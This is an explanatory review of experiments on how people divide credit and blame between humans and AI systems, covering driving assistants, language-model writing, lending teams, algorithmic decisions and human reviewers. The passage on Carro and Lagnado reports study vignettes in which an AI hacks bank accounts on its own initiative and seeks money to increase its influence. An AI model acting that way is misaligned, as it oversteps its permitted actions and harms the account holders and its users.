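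A follow-up with 194 people replaced the AI with a non-AI warning system. After a crash, participants held this system no more responsible when it was active than when it was inactive, whereas activating the AI had raised its responsibility rating by 47 points. This is good evidence that calling a device AI makes people assign it some responsibility for a crash. But the follow-up did not include a version in which the driver avoided the crash, so people might give an ordinary warning system just as much credit as an AI for preventing one.

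The evidence that only an AI reduces the driver's responsibility is weaker. After a crash, the driver's rating was 17 points lower with an active ordinary system and 28 points lower with an active AI, and the margins of error overlap. Longin and colleagues also ran the crash and no-crash versions in separate stages, so they did not randomly assign participants to an outcome. Differences in recruitment are unlikely to explain a gap of 86 points, but they could explain some of the smaller differences between outcomes.

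### An AI that gains no trust by catching mistakes

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, an AI visibly prevented a bad outcome, but this did not increase people's trust in it. The 157 participants played students planning a course schedule with a human adviser. In three of the six versions, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser did not notice at first. The adviser then found the problem using a rule book, asked an AI to check the schedule, or received an automatic alert from an AI monitoring the conversation. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

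Mistakes reduced trust in the adviser, and the AI's involvement didn't significantly change this effect. On a scale from 1 to 100, trust in an adviser who worked without AI averaged 85 when there was no mistake and 64 when there was one. For an adviser who asked the AI to check, the averages were 83 and 67. Participants who saw the AI catch a mistake trusted the AI about as much as participants whose AI had no mistake to catch.

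This is compatible with the large amount of credit that Longin and colleagues found, because giving credit for a past outcome need not change trust, which is an expectation about the future. Someone who already expected an AI to catch mistakes can give it full credit for catching one without expecting more of it next time. Under the updating rule described earlier, a student who expects 95% accuracy based on four observations should raise that only to 96% after one more correct answer. An experiment with 109 people in its AI conditions would probably miss such a small change.

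The experiments also made different comparisons. The AI in the driving story received its low rating when the driver crashed despite its help, whereas the AI in the advising experiment never failed and the student always got a valid schedule. The advising experiment did not ask participants who was responsible, so its conclusion that people still held the adviser responsible is an inference from the trust ratings.

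### The argument that users lose credit but keep the blame

A driver who brakes after a warning still does the driving, but someone who asks a language model for an essay may do little of the writing. *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) argues that such users may deserve less credit for good results while remaining just as open to blame for bad ones.

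The argument begins with a traditional view, shared by many legal standards, that people can deserve blame for unintended harm if they were reckless or negligent. Deserving blame requires no skill or effort, so a person can be entirely to blame for a mistake that took ten seconds. Credit is harder to earn because it requires effort, talent or sacrifice.

A language model can produce good text without much effort or talent from the user, so the user can claim much less credit for it. The user still has a duty to check the text before relying on it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues add that language models cannot assess the quality of the information they use, which makes this duty more important. A user who publishes unchecked text can therefore deserve a lot of blame if it is wrong and very little credit if it is right.

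They warn that this could create "achievement gaps" at work, where people produce useful results that they cannot claim as achievements. A translator who used to be praised for elegant translations may now spend the day checking a model's translations. Readers are served just as well, but the translator has fewer chances to excel and is still answerable for every error that gets through.

The argument is strongest for careless use. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Owning what one did not make*, point out that an architect can originate and direct a design without doing any construction. Directing a language model, choosing among its drafts and revising them can also be real contributions. Someone who spends a day doing this has a much better claim to credit than someone who accepts the first draft. Porsdam Mann and colleagues allow for such differences when they discuss intellectual property,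 where a user's rights depend on how much labour or creativity they contributed.

The claim about blame also depends on how reliable the model is. Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote about the models of early 2023. If a later model makes far fewer errors, publishing its text after a quick read is less negligent, and the user may deserve less blame for an error they miss.

### A test in four countries

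Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue about what users deserve, but people may not judge users that way. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* with 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. The post contains either useful information or harmful disinformation. Robin wrote it without AI, with a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or with a personalised model further trained on Robin's own earlier writing. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

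The table shows how using each model changed the average rating, compared with writing the post without AI. Stars mark statistically significant changes.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

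Singapore is missing from the table because a programming error showed information about language models to participants in the groups without AI, and the researchers had to discard those groups.

The American results fit the argument well. Using a standard model reduced Robin's credit by about 25 points and did not significantly change the blame. British participants were harsher than the argument predicts. They gave Robin less credit for a useful post and more blame for a harmful one. Earp and colleagues, who did not expect the extra blame, suggest that people may attribute a personalised model's errors to faults in the user's earlier writing. This cannot explain why British participants also blamed Robin more for using a standard model. Perhaps they considered it careless to use any language model for this purpose.

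The researchers' main prediction was that Robin would receive more credit for using a personalised model than a standard one, because the personalised model drew on Robin's past work. Robin did receive more credit in the United Kingdom (by 14 points), the United States (18) and Singapore (18), but the 5-point difference in China was not significant. Some participants cited effort and originality to explain their ratings. An American man thought the standard model "did all of the work", while a woman in Singapore saw the personalised model's output as based on Robin's own work.

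The researchers also predicted that the type of model would not affect blame. Only Chinese participants blamed Robin more for using the personalised model than the standard one, by 5 points (p = .045). This difference was no longer significant once they controlled for participants' experience with language models and attitudes to technology (p = .096). The evidence that Chinese participants differed from the others is therefore stronger for credit than for blame.

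Earp and colleagues conclude that a personalised model may partly close the achievement gap, since Robin did not get significantly less credit for using one than for writing without AI. But Robin's credit was on average 4 to 7 points lower in all three countries where the two were compared, and the difference in China was nearly significant (p = .058). Personalisation clearly recovered some of the lost credit in three countries, but the experiment can't show that all of it was recovered.

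In every country and condition, participants gave Robin more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one. This is weak evidence about AI, because the same gap appeared when Robin did not use AI, and because a point of credit may not mean the same as a point of blame. The effect of using AI on each rating separately is better evidence.

Robin's carelessness also limits what the experiment can show about blame. In every version, Robin only skimmed the post, so participants always had a reason to blame Robin that was unrelated to AI. They might have been more lenient towards someone who had checked the model's text carefully and missed one false claim.

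In Longin and colleagues' story, an active AI lowered the driver's responsibility by 43 points when there was no crash and by 28 when there was one. Like Robin, the driver lost more after a good outcome than after a bad one, but the driver also escaped some of the blame, while Robin's blame did not fall significantly in any country. One possible reason is that Robin could have taken an hour to read the post, while the driver had only moments to react. Longin and colleagues also asked about the AI's responsibility. Earp and colleagues asked only about Robin's, so their results cannot show whether the language model received the credit Robin lost.

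Robin might also have lost credit by getting help from a person. A politician who reads out a speechwriter's words puts in no more effort than one who reads out a language model's. To isolate the effect of AI, an experiment would have to compare a language model with a human ghostwriter while keeping the user's contribution the same. Hong and colleagues predict that the user would lose credit by switching from the human to the AI, and that any fall in blame would be smaller, but they have not tested this.

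These results create a problem for disclosure rules. Porsdam Mann and colleagues want publishers to require authors to state how they used a language model, and they disclosed their own use of ChatGPT to produce a brainstorming document. But in Earp and colleagues' experiment, participants who knew that Robin had used a standard model gave Robin less credit but did not blame Robin significantly less. Authors who expect readers to react this way have a reason to hide their use of AI.

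### Acceptance and rejection by an algorithm

People may also react differently to an AI's decision when they benefit from it themselves. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies of favourable and unfavourable decisions about consumers. In most of them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*, the researchers told participants that a person or an algorithm had accepted or rejected their application for something such as a loan or a membership. Participants then rated the company.

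Participants thought better of the company when a person accepted them than when an algorithm did. It made much less difference who rejected them. Most of the managers in the researchers' survey had expected the opposite, that customers would particularly dislike rejection by an algorithm and would not mind who accepted them.

Yalcin and colleagues attribute the result to how people explain their own successes and failures. People like to think they earned an acceptance. This is easier when a person made the decision, because they assume a person recognised their individual merits, whereas an algorithm would "reduce you to a number just like everyone else" (Rotterdam School of Management, 2022). After a rejection, people protect their self-esteem by blaming the decision maker. They can do this equally well by calling a person biased or by accusing an algorithm of ignoring what makes them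 unusual.

On this explanation, people are less pleased when an algorithm accepts them because they can take less credit for it themselves. How much credit they give the algorithm has little to do with it. The reaction is not entirely logical. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, notes in Knowledge at Wharton's *How do customers feel about algorithms* that people expect algorithms to be more objective than humans, so an algorithm's approval could be better evidence that they deserved it.

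Making the algorithm seem more human improved people's reactions to being accepted. In one study, every participant received an acceptance from a country club. Participants liked the club about equally whether the decision came from a person called Sam or from an algorithm presented as a cartoon character called Sam, but they liked the club less when an ordinary algorithm made the decision. Telling people that an employee had monitored the algorithm did little to improve their reactions. When the researchers did not say who had made the decision, participants reacted as though a person had. A company can therefore please accepted customers more by not disclosing its algorithm, which gives it a reason to resist transparency.

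Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, found a difference after unfavourable decisions instead. In six experiments with 2,794 participants, people judged these decisions fairer and reacted less negatively when an AI had made them than when a human had. The experiments covered disputes between employees, resource allocation at work and judgements of fault. People saw the AI as fairer partly because they thought it had no emotions. Reminding participants that AI can be biased reduced the difference.

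Choi and Chao expected people to judge favourable decisions equally fair whoever made them, since people who get what they want have little reason to question how the decision was made. If so, their results resemble those of Yalcin and colleagues more than they seem to, because in both patterns the outcome matters less to people when an algorithm makes the decision. Suppose people rate a human's favourable decision 80 and an unfavourable one 40. An algorithm might receive 70 and 40 in Yalcin and colleagues' pattern, and 80 and 50 in Choi and Chao's. In both cases, the outcome changes the rating by 40 points for the human and 30 for the algorithm, so the asymmetry is −10.

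The results may conflict over where the difference appears because the studies covered different decisions. People are likely to feel proud when their application for a loan or a club is accepted. An employee who loses a dispute is more likely to suspect that the manager favoured the other side, and may find it reassuring that an AI has no personal ties to either side. The studies also measured different things. Yalcin and colleagues asked what people thought of the company, while Choi and Chao focused on whether the decision maker was fair.

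In a newer study, *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang, Fan and Qi (2026) found that people can also accept bad news less readily from an AI. They asked 250 seventh-grade pupils in China to imagine losing 4 out of 10 marks on a mathematics exercise. The pupils judged the deduction less fair, and were less willing to accept it, when an AI system had marked the work than when their regular teacher had. Explaining the deduction widened the gap in perceived fairness, although the researchers had expected explanations to make the AI more acceptable.

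Pupils know their teacher, whereas Choi and Chao's participants read about an HR manager they had never met, so familiarity may explain part of the difference. But Zhang and colleagues assigned just one whole class to each of the four versions of the story. A class that happened to like its mathematics teacher, or to have had a bad experience with marking software, could have produced the same result. The study also had no version in which pupils received a good mark, so it cannot show whether they would have been less pleased to receive one from an AI.

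## Dividing responsibility between a person and an AI

Many AI systems work alongside a person who can question or correct them. A bank's software may recommend a loan that an officer then approves, and a driver may watch the road while the car steers itself. When something goes wrong, people who hear about it have to divide the responsibility. Experiments have found that they sometimes blame the person for a failure that was mostly the AI's, and sometimes excuse the person because the AI made the recommendation.

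### Drivers and operators who take the blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to judge accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary and a secondary driver, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

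In an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), the machine received less blame when it shared the car with a human than when machines filled both roles. People may blame each culprit less when there are two, but that can't explain the difference, because there were two in both cases. The machine's position can't explain it either, because the difference appeared whether the machine was the primary or the secondary driver. Participants also rated humans and machines as equally competent, which rules out a belief that machines drive worse. Even passengers in fully autonomous cars received some blame, perhaps because people think that getting into such a car means accepting some responsibility for it.

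The researchers warned that the public may react too mildly when the AI in a shared-control car malfunctions. If juries set the safety standards for these cars one case at a time, carmakers may face too little pressure to fix the software. Federal law might have to set the standards instead.

In these stories the human driver had also made a mistake and so deserved some blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is about people who had little control over what went wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and harms the operator. Examples in The Observer's *Moral crumple zones* include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety driver in a self-driving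 Uber car.

Elish drew the idea from studying well-known accidents and their media coverage. Such cases can show that people blamed an operator for something largely outside the operator's control, but not that they would have blamed the operator less if a human colleague had done the machine's part of the work. People also don't direct all their anger at the operator. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people there attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death.

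### An AI or a human as the other half of the team

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 1,801 people read stories about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. The team was either an employee and an AI system or two employees, a comparison that accident records lack. An internal investigation found that the team had made a serious mistake or, in one version, a minor one. Nothing in the story indicated which member had caused it.

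Participants divided responsibility with a slider. A score of 100 meant the employee was fully responsible, 0 meant the other member was, and 50 was an equal split. In some versions participants imagined being the employee, and in others they judged someone else. The table shows the employee's average share.

| Study | Employee | Mistake | Teamed with AI | Teamed with human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
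| 1 | Participant | Discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | Someone else | Falsified client finances | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 | Someone else | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | Participant | Loans that clients could not repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | Someone else | Discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | Participant | Discrimination | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

(The paper gives the first average in Study 2 as both 64.6 and 65.6. Only 64.6 fits the overall effect of 12.15 points that it reports for that study.)

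In every version, the employee was held more responsible when the other team member was an AI. It made no significant difference whether the team had falsified clients' finances or merely misnumbered some files and made colleagues work overtime.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. People see an AI as working within limits that others have set, so they see the human as the one who could have acted differently. In Study 2, participants also used sliders to rate which member had more autonomy, and the employee scored about 71 when paired with an AI and 53 when paired with a colleague. But this difference statistically accounted for less than half of the extra responsibility (5.3 of 12.2 points). Participants also rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their earlier answers.

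Two other explanations had less support. Participants felt no more threatened by an AI than by a human colleague, and those who did feel threatened took less responsibility, which counts against the idea that people take responsibility to feel important when an AI threatens their sense of worth. Perceived mind, the other explanation, did not predict how participants divided responsibility, although they saw less of a mind in the AI than in the human colleague. Joo did find a link between perceived mind and responsibility, but mainly for the capacity to feel, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues asked about abilities such as remembering and planning.

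The researchers did not preregister the studies by publicly committing to their analyses before collecting the data. However, the effect recurred in four separate samples, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A more serious problem is that the slider forced participants to divide all the responsibility between the two members of the team. Someone who thinks software cannot be responsible for anything, and who would rather blame the bank or the developer, could only move the AI's share onto the employee.

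People also disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. In Study 2, most answers were fairly close to an equal split when both members were human, but in the falsified finances case, answers were about twice as spread out when one member was an AI. Some people evidently put most of the responsibility on the AI, even though the average moved towards the employee.

### An AI that chooses the harmful act

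The lending stories did not describe what the AI had done wrong. People can blame an AI much more than its user when they know that the AI chose the harmful act itself. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking into bank accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI 78 points of blame and the user 45. They also judged that the AI had done more to cause the losses and had been better able to foresee them.

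A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. When the user told it to hack bank accounts, the user received 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When the user asked only for money, the AI received 74 and the user 50. In a third version, the AI also chose the goal of making money, because it had worked out that money would increase its influence. Blame barely changed (73 for the AI and 49 for the user), although the AI was far more autonomous. Like the passengers in the fully autonomous cars, the users in the last two versions received considerable blame even though they had done very little.

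Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human carried it out. Comparing these stories with the originals shows how much blame a human and an AI each received in the same role.

| Part in the story | Blame if human | Blame if AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 86.8 | 57.3 | 29.5 |
| Carries out the order to hack | 87.1 | 47.5 | 39.6 |
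| Asks only for money | 49.7 | 25.9 | 23.8 |
| Is asked for money and chooses to hack | 93.9 | 73.8 | 20.1 |

An AI that chose to hack received more blame than its user but less than a human who made the same choice. People were most lenient towards an AI that followed orders, but they hardly excused a human for doing so, presumably because a human can refuse.

These comparisons are not fully matched. The original and swapped stories came from separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned between them. Every story also paired a human with an AI, so changing who carried out the order changed who gave it. Because Carro and Lagnado had no version with two humans, their results can't show whether the user who asked for money would have received more or less blame if a human assistant had robbed the banks.

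*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) also found that responsibility shifted from a person to an AI as the AI did more of the work. The 300 participants read about a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating information. In one version, the AI only searched for and organised documents. In another, it wrote the recommendation, which a human reviewer could examine and reject. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors. The reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 4.4 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while the AI's rose from 2.0 to 3.2 to 4.8.

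This is consistent with people holding the reviewer responsible for what the reviewer could control. But the AI's tasks, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene all changed together, so Liu and Li can't tell which mattered. Testing whether an override button keeps a reviewer responsible would require two stories that differ only in whether the reviewer has one.

### Delegating to a machine for real money

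When the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, passengers of its rival Lufthansa noticed that tickets had become much more expensive. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". An early version of *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) begins with this case and asks whether he was right about how people react.

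*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports an experiment with 149 people at a German university. Each solved ten visual puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would count. The substitute was another participant for one group and an algorithm for the other. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make errors as often as the people in the room and showed participants its record. The computer then picked one puzzle at random, and a third person received extra money if the answer that counted was right.

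The third person could raise or lower the decision maker's pay by up to €4, and chose an amount for each possible case before learning what had happened. The table gives the average change in euro cents.

| Substitute available | Outcome | Own answers used | Substitute's answers used | Gain from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Good | +203 | +209 | 7 |
| Machine | Good | +238 | +270 | 32 |
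| Human | Bad | +73 | +83 | 10 |
| Machine | Bad | +85 | +130 | 44 |

The average response in every condition was a reward, so people reacted to failure mainly by giving less. After a bad outcome, those who had delegated to a machine lost less of their reward than those who had relied on themselves (p = .041). Delegating to a human brought no significant benefit. After a good outcome, delegating to a machine or a human made no significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help people avoid punishment, and that those who use them don't lose recognition when things go well.

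The figures give only weak support for the idea that the outcome changes how people judge delegating to a machine rather than a human. People who delegated to a machine were rewarded about 26 cents more than those who delegated to a human after a success, and about 35 cents more after a failure. The gap between those figures is about 9 cents, while individual rewards commonly varied by €2 around the average. Feier and colleagues report no direct test of the machine against the human substitute. One result can easily fall just under the usual significance threshold and another above it even when the groups do not really differ. A safer reading is that delegating to the machine did not make people look worse after either outcome.

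Participants do not seem to have expected any protection. Of those who could delegate to the machine, 56% did, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a human, but the difference was not significant. People mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

### Following selfish advice

Someone who only takes advice still makes the decision, so they have less of an excuse for it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested how far advice excuses a selfish choice. Decision makers could keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Before choosing, some read advice to be selfish or generous, written by either another person or the language model GPT-4.

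A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. For each combination of advice and choice, they could spend up to 20 of their own points, and each point they spent took 3 from the decision maker. They knew what the advice recommended and who or what wrote it, but did not read it, so the quality of the writing could not affect their judgments.

| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent on punishment, human adviser | Points spent on punishment, AI adviser |
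|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Selfish people who had received no advice drew 5.41 points of punishment. Advice to be selfish therefore partly excused selfishness, and ignoring advice to be generous increased the punishment. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made no significant difference. The researchers had predicted that selfish advice from a human would be the better excuse, and the study was large enough to make the null result informative. After selfish advice, punishment probably differed between human and AI advisers by no more than a third of a point in either direction.

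People held an AI adviser slightly less responsible than a human one. On a scale where 100 meant that the adviser was fully responsible, a human whose selfish advice someone had followed scored 37.8 and an AI scored 35.7. When the advice was generous, the scores were 37.5 and 35.0, so the gap was nearly the same for good and bad choices. Leib and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and they suggest that the gap may have been too small for anyone to spend money on.

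A person who followed an AI kept slightly more of the responsibility than one who followed a human adviser, but the shift was only 2 points, compared with 7 to 13 for the bank employees. The shift may have been smaller because the decision maker clearly had the final choice with either adviser. In the lending stories, participants had to guess who had decided what, so their general beliefs about AI could influence their answers more.

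### Why the results point in different directions

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they compare the AI with. The employee whose team falsified clients' finances received 65% of the responsibility when she worked with an AI and 51% when she worked with a colleague, so the AI seems to have added to her share. If the comparison were instead with processing the loans alone, when she would have borne all the responsibility, the AI would seem to have removed about a third of it. The driver in Longin and colleagues' study was held less responsible when the AI assistant was active because the comparison was with an assistant that was switched off, not with a human passenger. A person who works with an AI can therefore receive less blame than if she had worked alone but more than if she had worked with another person.

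Discretion, meaning the freedom to decide what to do, has the clearest effect. People blamed the AI more and the user less when the AI chose to hack the banks than when the user ordered it to. Giving the AI still more freedom had no further effect, which suggests that people mainly care about who chose the harmful act. In Nyilasy and colleagues' study, beliefs about discretion also partly explain why people assigned extra responsibility to employees.

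Who acted last matters less when a person instructs an AI than when one person instructs another. Carro and Lagnado cite experiments by Cheung and others in which one person ordered a harmful act and another carried it out. People generally saw the one who carried it out as the cause. When a user ordered an AI to hack bank accounts, participants saw the user as the main cause, even though the AI acted last. The order of events had more influence when both agents were machines. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a software tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the tool 79 points of blame and the language model 70.

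Dividing the AI in two also lowered the user's blame from 50 points to 28, though the user had done nothing differently. Participants rated everyone on separate scales, so they didn't have to take points from one to give to another. Mentioning the AI's developer lowered the user's ratings too, especially when the user had asked only for money, but hardly changed the AI's. In one version the developer had skipped security tests, and in another it had found that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the losses.

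In a real scandal, reporters would soon ask who had built the software and who had bought it. If people then blamed the employee less, as they did the user in Carro and Lagnado's study, the extra 7 to 13 points in the lending experiments would partly reflect how few culprits people could choose from in the questionnaire. This also suggests that a company could protect itself with a report that names only an employee and "the system", which leaves the employee as the only human to blame.

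### How users judge themselves

Unlike outside observers, people who use an AI have a personal stake in how credit and blame are divided. Self-serving attribution is the tendency to claim successes for oneself and blame failures on someone or something else. A student who passes an exam may credit her hard work, while one who fails may blame unfair questions or, if she used an AI adviser, its advice.

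*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) looked for this tendency in 342 Chinese undergraduates, who answered 24 questions about logic, data and the credibility of claims. One group worked alone. The other two groups gave a first answer, discussed the question with ChatGPT and then gave a final answer. ChatGPT recommended the right answer about two-thirds of the time.

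Before finalising each answer, students in one of the ChatGPT groups also had to give their own reason for it, identify which part of ChatGPT's explanation rested on evidence rather than fluent writing, and say what would make them reject its recommendation.

After learning whether they had been right, students rated on a seven-point scale how far the result was due to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task. Ren averaged the first two ratings as internal causes and the last two as external causes, and combined them as follows:

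self-serving index = ½ × [(internal − external after right answers) + (external − internal after wrong answers)]

Suppose a student rates internal causes at 5.0 and external causes at 4.6 after right answers, and swaps the two ratings after wrong ones. The difference between the ratings is 0.4 in both cases, so the index is 0.4. A student who explained successes and failures the same way would score zero.

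The average was 0.42 among students who only used ChatGPT and 0.21 among those who also reflected (p = .002). After wrong answers, students who did not reflect blamed the AI's advice about half a point more than those who did. Reflection also reduced how often students accepted wrong advice, from 62% to 40%.

Ren interprets the higher index as a bias, but it may be partly accurate. Students who did not reflect followed bad advice more often, so more of their mistakes did come from ChatGPT. Ren's figures for accuracy and accepted advice imply that about three-quarters of their wrong answers repeated a wrong recommendation, compared with about half in the reflection group. So a student who says "ChatGPT misled me" is often right, though she may still be overlooking her own failure to check. To measure bias separately, a researcher would have to compare students who made the same mistake after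 receiving the same advice.

Some of the published figures also conflict. Ren reports that the final answers of students who did not reflect matched ChatGPT's 59% of the time, but the figure must be at least 80% given how accurate the students were and how often they accepted wrong advice. The exact sizes of the effects are therefore uncertain.

The experiment can't show that AI makes people more self-serving. Students who worked alone had no AI to credit or blame, so Ren could not calculate a comparable index for them. The experiment also had no group with a human tutor, and students might have blamed a human just as readily for the same bad advice.

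Researchers can also detect self-serving attribution by comparing how people judge themselves with how they judge others. Dong and Bocian (2024) found that people hold an AI morally responsible for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. If so, users who have done something wrong with an AI's help will think the AI shares the blame, while everyone else will blame only the user.

Nyilasy and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because participants who imagined themselves as the employee took more responsibility when their partner was an AI than when it was a colleague. They conclude that the effect is strong enough to overcome self-serving bias. Study 4 asked some participants about themselves and others about an employee called Jo, and its results suggest that the two tendencies coexist. Participants gave themselves 8.5 points less responsibility than others gave Jo when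 the partner was an AI, and 9.8 points less when the partner was human. The gap was similar in both cases, but both the participants and Jo were given more responsibility when the partner was an AI.

Participants in Study 4 gave an AI a larger share of the responsibility when they judged themselves, as Dong and Bocian would expect, but they treated a human colleague the same way. The mistake was also imaginary, so they lost nothing by accepting more responsibility. The study didn't include any successes, so it can't show whether people claim more of the credit for good work when their partner is an AI.

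Studies of people who made real choices have found little difference between sharing responsibility with an AI and sharing it with another person. Feier and colleagues cite an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which people decided how to share money with someone else. Those who decided jointly with a machine felt about as responsible and as guilty as those who decided with another person. Leib and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who received advice on an ethical decision felt that they shared responsibility with an AI adviser as much as with a human one.

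## How the AI label changes what reviewers correct

Organisations that use AI for important decisions often appoint a reviewer, a person who checks the AI's outputs and can override them by putting a different output in their place. In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, the economist Rigissa Megalokonomou describes the standard reassurance about AI as "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work". It depends on four premises:

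1. Reviewers notice errors.
2. They correct an error whoever made it.
3. They learn from outcomes how closely to check.
4. They trace a failure to the right source.

Review can be worthwhile even if none of these four premises holds perfectly. A reviewer who catches half of an AI's errors and leaves its correct outputs alone still halves the number of errors. But managers who assume all four hold will overestimate how many errors their reviewers catch, and may adopt an AI they would otherwise have considered too unreliable.

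### Whether reviewers notice errors

The main threat to the first premise is automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output with too little checking. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors and commission errors. A radiologist makes an omission error by overlooking a brain bleed because the AI did not flag it, and a commission error by treating a healthy patient because the AI flagged a bleed, even though the scan and symptoms suggest otherwise. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), explained automation bias as a problem of attention. People are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have many other things to think about.

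*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and others in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

How often reviewers adopt an AI's errors depends on how researchers count. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read lung samples with and without an AI's help. Only 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. But pathologists could adopt an error only in the 120 readings where the AI was wrong, so the more informative figure is 12 in 120, or 10%. The nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment accepted half of the wrong recommendations, though that figure includes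 cases they might have got wrong anyway.

Reviewers can also underrate an AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions less weight than they deserved, and that the predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence. Two readings of one scan share much of the same information, so a reviewer who treats them as independent will be too confident when they agree, even if the reviewer underrates the AI in general.

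Warning people about AI errors helps somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of participants who had been told about AI errors later said they had noticed some in the AI's results, compared with 82% of those who had not, but the two groups' estimates of how often the AI had erred did not differ significantly (24% and 21%). Noticing that an AI sometimes errs is also easier than noticing each error. Participants who accepted more of the AI's biased advice rated it as more helpful, so the people who most needed to check it carefully were the least likely to see a reason to.

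### Faulty risk scores at a child welfare hotline

De-Arteaga and colleagues provide rare evidence from real decisions. Call workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from public records about the family. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from the home was high enough, the screen showed the investigation as mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

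The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some scores too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers took notice of the tool. Among cases whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory, they investigated 58% before its introduction and 71% afterwards, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

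They still used their own judgment, however. They investigated 66% of the cases that the screen showed as mandatory, but only 57% of those it showed as mandatory by mistake. They did better when the fault had lowered the score. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. The extra suspicion was usually justified, since social workers opened a case after more than half of their visits to families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% for the others in that range.

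This is good evidence that people can limit the damage from a faulty algorithm, but it does not show that the workers noticed the fault. They could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records. A worker who relies partly on such information will depart from a wrong score more often than from a correct one, even without suspecting that the scores are faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had shown them the data behind each score, which implies that they had not. Reviewers can therefore correct some errors without noticing them, as long as they form their own judgement.

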